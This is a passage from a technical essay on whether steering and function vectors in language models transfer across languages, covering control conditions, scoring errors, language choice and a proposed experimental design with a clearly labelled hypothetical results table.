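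The model's ability also matters. Within each of Nadaf's models, a task's accuracy without a vector correlated strongly with its accuracy with one ($r$ = 0.72 to 0.87). Vectors for naming a word's category ("apple → fruit") reached 9% accuracy in base Llama 3.1 8B and 90% in base Gemma 2 9B. If a vector works in English but fails in Swahili, the model may therefore simply know little Swahili. Prompting the model with solved Swahili examples would test this directly.

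Scoring can produce both false failures and false successes. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* counts an output as correct only if it exactly matches a single answer. The researchers acknowledge that this underrates performance on antonyms and translations. It does little harm to comparisons between conditions within one language, but it could create a difference in scores between languages if one language's answer key is poorer than the other's.

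The opposite error can come from words spelled the same in both languages, such as "animal", "base" and "cage" in a French–English prompt from *When Meanings Meet* (2026). One control in the paper inserts a state from a prompt that only asks the model to copy English words. Another inserts states from prompts with the same language pair as the application prompt, which is the translation equivalent of a same-language control.

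### Why success needs controls too

If accuracy improves after a researcher adds a vector from another language, the vector's content may not be the reason. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* reports an experiment that shows this. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked mathematics problems in English, followed by a question in one of 12 other languages. They built a vector for each language by averaging the differences between the model's hidden states on parallel texts in that language and in English. Then they replaced each language's vector with other vectors of the same length.

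| Vector | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01 | |
| The question's own language | 65.87 | +4.86 |
| Nearest language | 63.59 | +2.58 |
| Random | 62.43 | +1.42 |
| Most distant language | 62.10 | +1.09 |

More than half of the 2.58-point gain from the nearest language could come from adding any vector of that length, which would look like transfer without the random vectors for comparison. The scores for individual languages move in steps of 1.19 points, which implies 84 questions per language and 1,008 in all. The scores for the random and most distant vectors therefore differ by only about three questions, too few to rank them.

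The random vectors may have helped because the researchers chose the best layer, strength and position for each vector on separate validation questions. They note that this search can partly adapt even a random direction to the task. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, random vectors achieved about two thirds of the gain from the languages' own vectors (1.99 of 2.93 points), although the random vectors had a fixed length of 1 in that test.

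Random vectors do not always help. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated outputs as much as the steering vectors do. The steering vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. The effect of random vectors seems to depend on the task and the chosen settings, so researchers have to measure it each time.

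A random vector is also a weak control because it lacks everything that real task vectors have in common. For example, an antonym vector and a synonym vector might both make the model answer with a single related word instead of continuing the sentence. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) makes this argument for vectors from instructions to reason according to different ethical theories. Comparing two such vectors cancels the effect of having an instruction at all, if that effect is the same for both, but comparing one of them with a random vector does not.

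For word relations, this means using a vector for the wrong operation. Shih and colleagues found that their Llama model responded selectively to the function vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. Because they tested each model on a different task, the difference could come from the models or the tasks.

Combining vectors has a similar pitfall. Davidson and colleagues usually got higher accuracy by adding both a vector from examples and one from instructions, but in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. If English and French antonym vectors worked better together than alone, a researcher would have to rule out that the gain came only from a stronger intervention before concluding that the vectors contain different information.

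### Do fixed labels avoid the output-language problem?

Function vectors transfer very well between languages in one kind of task. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, researchers extracted vectors from sentences in five languages with emotion labels such as "fear" and "joy", then added them to zero-shot prompts that listed colours and countries as well as emotions. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B often chose from the wrong list, answering "yellow" in one case. The table gives the model's F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed and wrongly assigned emotions.

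| Language of the sentence | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 48.6 | 45.4–50.2 |
| German | 0.5 | 35.6 | 36.2–39.2 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 42.2 | 40.7–42.7 |
| Spanish | 8.0 | 54.0 | 49.4–53.9 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 64.6 | 57.8–60.3 |

On average, vectors from the same language scored 49.0 and vectors from other languages 47.6. For German sentences, vectors from all four other languages scored higher than the German vectors.

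This transfer avoids the output-language problem because the output language never changes. The prompts printed in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* use English labels even when the sentence is in German. A vector that contained "answer in English" would help with every input language. An antonym vector has to work with a different set of answers in each language, so the emotion results do not predict how it would behave.

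The shared labels and layout may also account for part of the high similarity between the vectors. Nadaf's results are another reason not to infer transfer from similarity. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two wordings explained at most about an additional 1% of the variation in transfer.

The only baseline in the emotion experiment was the prompt without a vector. A vector that only directed the model to the list of emotions would produce a large gain, because the model could then use its existing ability to judge the sentence. Extracting a vector from the same sentences with shuffled labels would test this. Another test would be to translate the labels, so that German prompts had the answer "Angst" instead of "fear", and see which word the German vector made more likely in an English prompt.

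Fixed labels can also become part of the vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average standardized effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels and about zero with the labels reversed. A vector that contained only the meaning of the answer should have had a similar effect in both cases.

### Which language to extract from

Transfer experiments need same-language vectors as a control, but vectors from another language may score higher. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, studied ordinary few-shot prompts without vectors, with four examples in one language and a question in the same language or another. They tested up to 18 languages on seven benchmarks, in six models with at most 4 billion parameters. Examples in the question's own language gave the best result in only about 24% of cases, and English examples gave the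 worst in about 16%. So if a French vector beats an English one in English prompts, that alone is no reason to suspect an error.

They also looked for properties of the two languages that predicted performance. Similarity in syntax, sounds or ancestry had little consistent relation to it. Alignment inside the model, measured by comparing the last-layer states for parallel sentences, was a better predictor, although how well it predicted performance varied between tasks and models. It would therefore make sense to choose language pairs for a transfer experiment by measured alignment, rather than assume that French and Spanish are an easier pair than French and Thai.

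The correlation with alignment may partly reflect how well a model handles each language. A language with little training data is likely to be poorly aligned with most others, and the model will also answer fewer questions correctly in it, whatever the language of the examples. Keeping the question language fixed while varying the example language would remove this effect.

A similar problem affects their finding that languages in which models perform well are poor sources of examples ($r$ = −0.93). They rated each source by its average performance on all *other* languages. If the language of the examples made no difference, and models scored 80 on English questions, 60 on French and 40 on Thai, then English would get (60 + 40)/2 = 50 as a source, French 60 and Thai 70. The ranking is reversed only because each source's average leaves out questions in its own language.

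Philippy and colleagues also tested how often models answered in the requested language when generating text. Neither alignment nor linguistic similarity correlated strongly with how often they did. If the same holds for task vectors, alignment might help predict whether an antonym operation transfers, but not whether the model answers in English ("cold") or French ("froid").

### A full experimental design

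An experiment that separates these explanations could use three operations (antonym, synonym and translation into German) in three languages (English, French and Chinese). Translating into a fourth language keeps the output language of translation the same for all three input languages. A vector for each operation would be extracted from each language and applied in all three, giving 27 combinations, including nine same-language controls.

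1. For each operation, choose words whose answers in the different languages do not begin with the same token. Use separate words to build the vectors, choose the settings and test.
2. Measure accuracy with solved examples in every language.
3. Select the heads on equal numbers of prompts from all three languages, and build the vectors from two prompt formats.
4. Choose the layer and strength on same-language prompts, and keep them fixed for the main test.
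5. Add each vector to zero-shot prompts, and count correct answers in the extraction language as well as in the application language.
6. Repeat the test with 20 random vectors of the same length, and with vectors for the wrong operation from the same extraction language.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes similar rules. It measures steering strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, so that strengths can be compared across models. It also requires that a vector push the model towards its own answer over a competing one, that the competing vector do the reverse, and that random vectors do neither. Under these rules, in a French prompt about "chaud", an English antonym vector should push the model towards "froid" over "brûlant", and an English synonym vector should do the reverse.

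The next table shows hypothetical results for English antonym vectors in French prompts. Each figure is the percentage of 200 test words for which the model gives a French opposite, except in the column for English opposites. Without a vector or examples, the model gives a French opposite for 8% of the words. The English vector works in English prompts in every case.

| Explanation | French examples, no vector | French antonym vector | English antonym vector | English antonym vector: English opposites | English synonym vector | Random vectors |
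|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared operation | 80 | 60 | 55 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Operation combined with English | 80 | 60 | 14 | 43 | 9 | 8 |
| Push towards any related word | 80 | 60 | 55 | 4 | 51 | 8 |
| Effect of any added vector | 80 | 60 | 31 | 3 | 29 | 30 |
| Model weak in French | 18 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Method or settings unsuited to French | 80 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Vector specific to English | 80 | 60 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

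In the first row, the English vector achieves most of what the French one does. If the French synonym vector also gives 9% opposites, the share of the specific effect that transfers is

$$\frac{55 - 9}{60 - 9} \approx 0.90.$$

The difference between 55% and 60% would not be meaningful by itself. With 200 words, its standard error is about 5 points, assuming the two results are independent.

The English antonym vector also scores 55% in the third row, and only a comparison with the synonym vector shows that the effect has little to do with antonyms. This could happen if a word on its own already makes the model more likely to produce its opposite, as it did for some words in the LLaMA models that Hendel and colleagues tested.

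If an experiment added an English vector and counted only French opposites, the four results of 11% to 14% would look alike. In one, the operation transfers but the model answers in English. In two others, the French vector also fails, so we can't tell whether the operation transfers. Only the last row is evidence that the vector depends on the language it was extracted from.

If every vector fails in Chinese prompts, including the Chinese vectors, the likely cause is the model's poor Chinese or the form of the prompts. If the synonym vectors fail in all three languages while the others work, the method has probably not captured the synonym operation. The evidence for a difference between languages is strongest when vectors for several operations work in their own language and fail in the others.

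Before accepting the last row, the researcher would need to search for better settings for the English vector in French prompts, try the second prompt format, and read the answers marked wrong. Even then, the result would apply only to this vector. The selected heads might miss features for the operation that the model shares across languages, like those that Lindsey and colleagues moved between languages in Claude.

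Removing the vectors' directions, as Laiyk and colleagues did for translation, would give more direct evidence than a failed transfer. Suppose that removing the English direction reduced accuracy on English antonyms from 80% to 35% but left French at 78%, and that removing the French direction reduced accuracy in French but not in English. The model would then depend on different directions for the two languages. If removing either direction reduced accuracy in both languages, the model would be using something common to both, even though neither vector had transferred.
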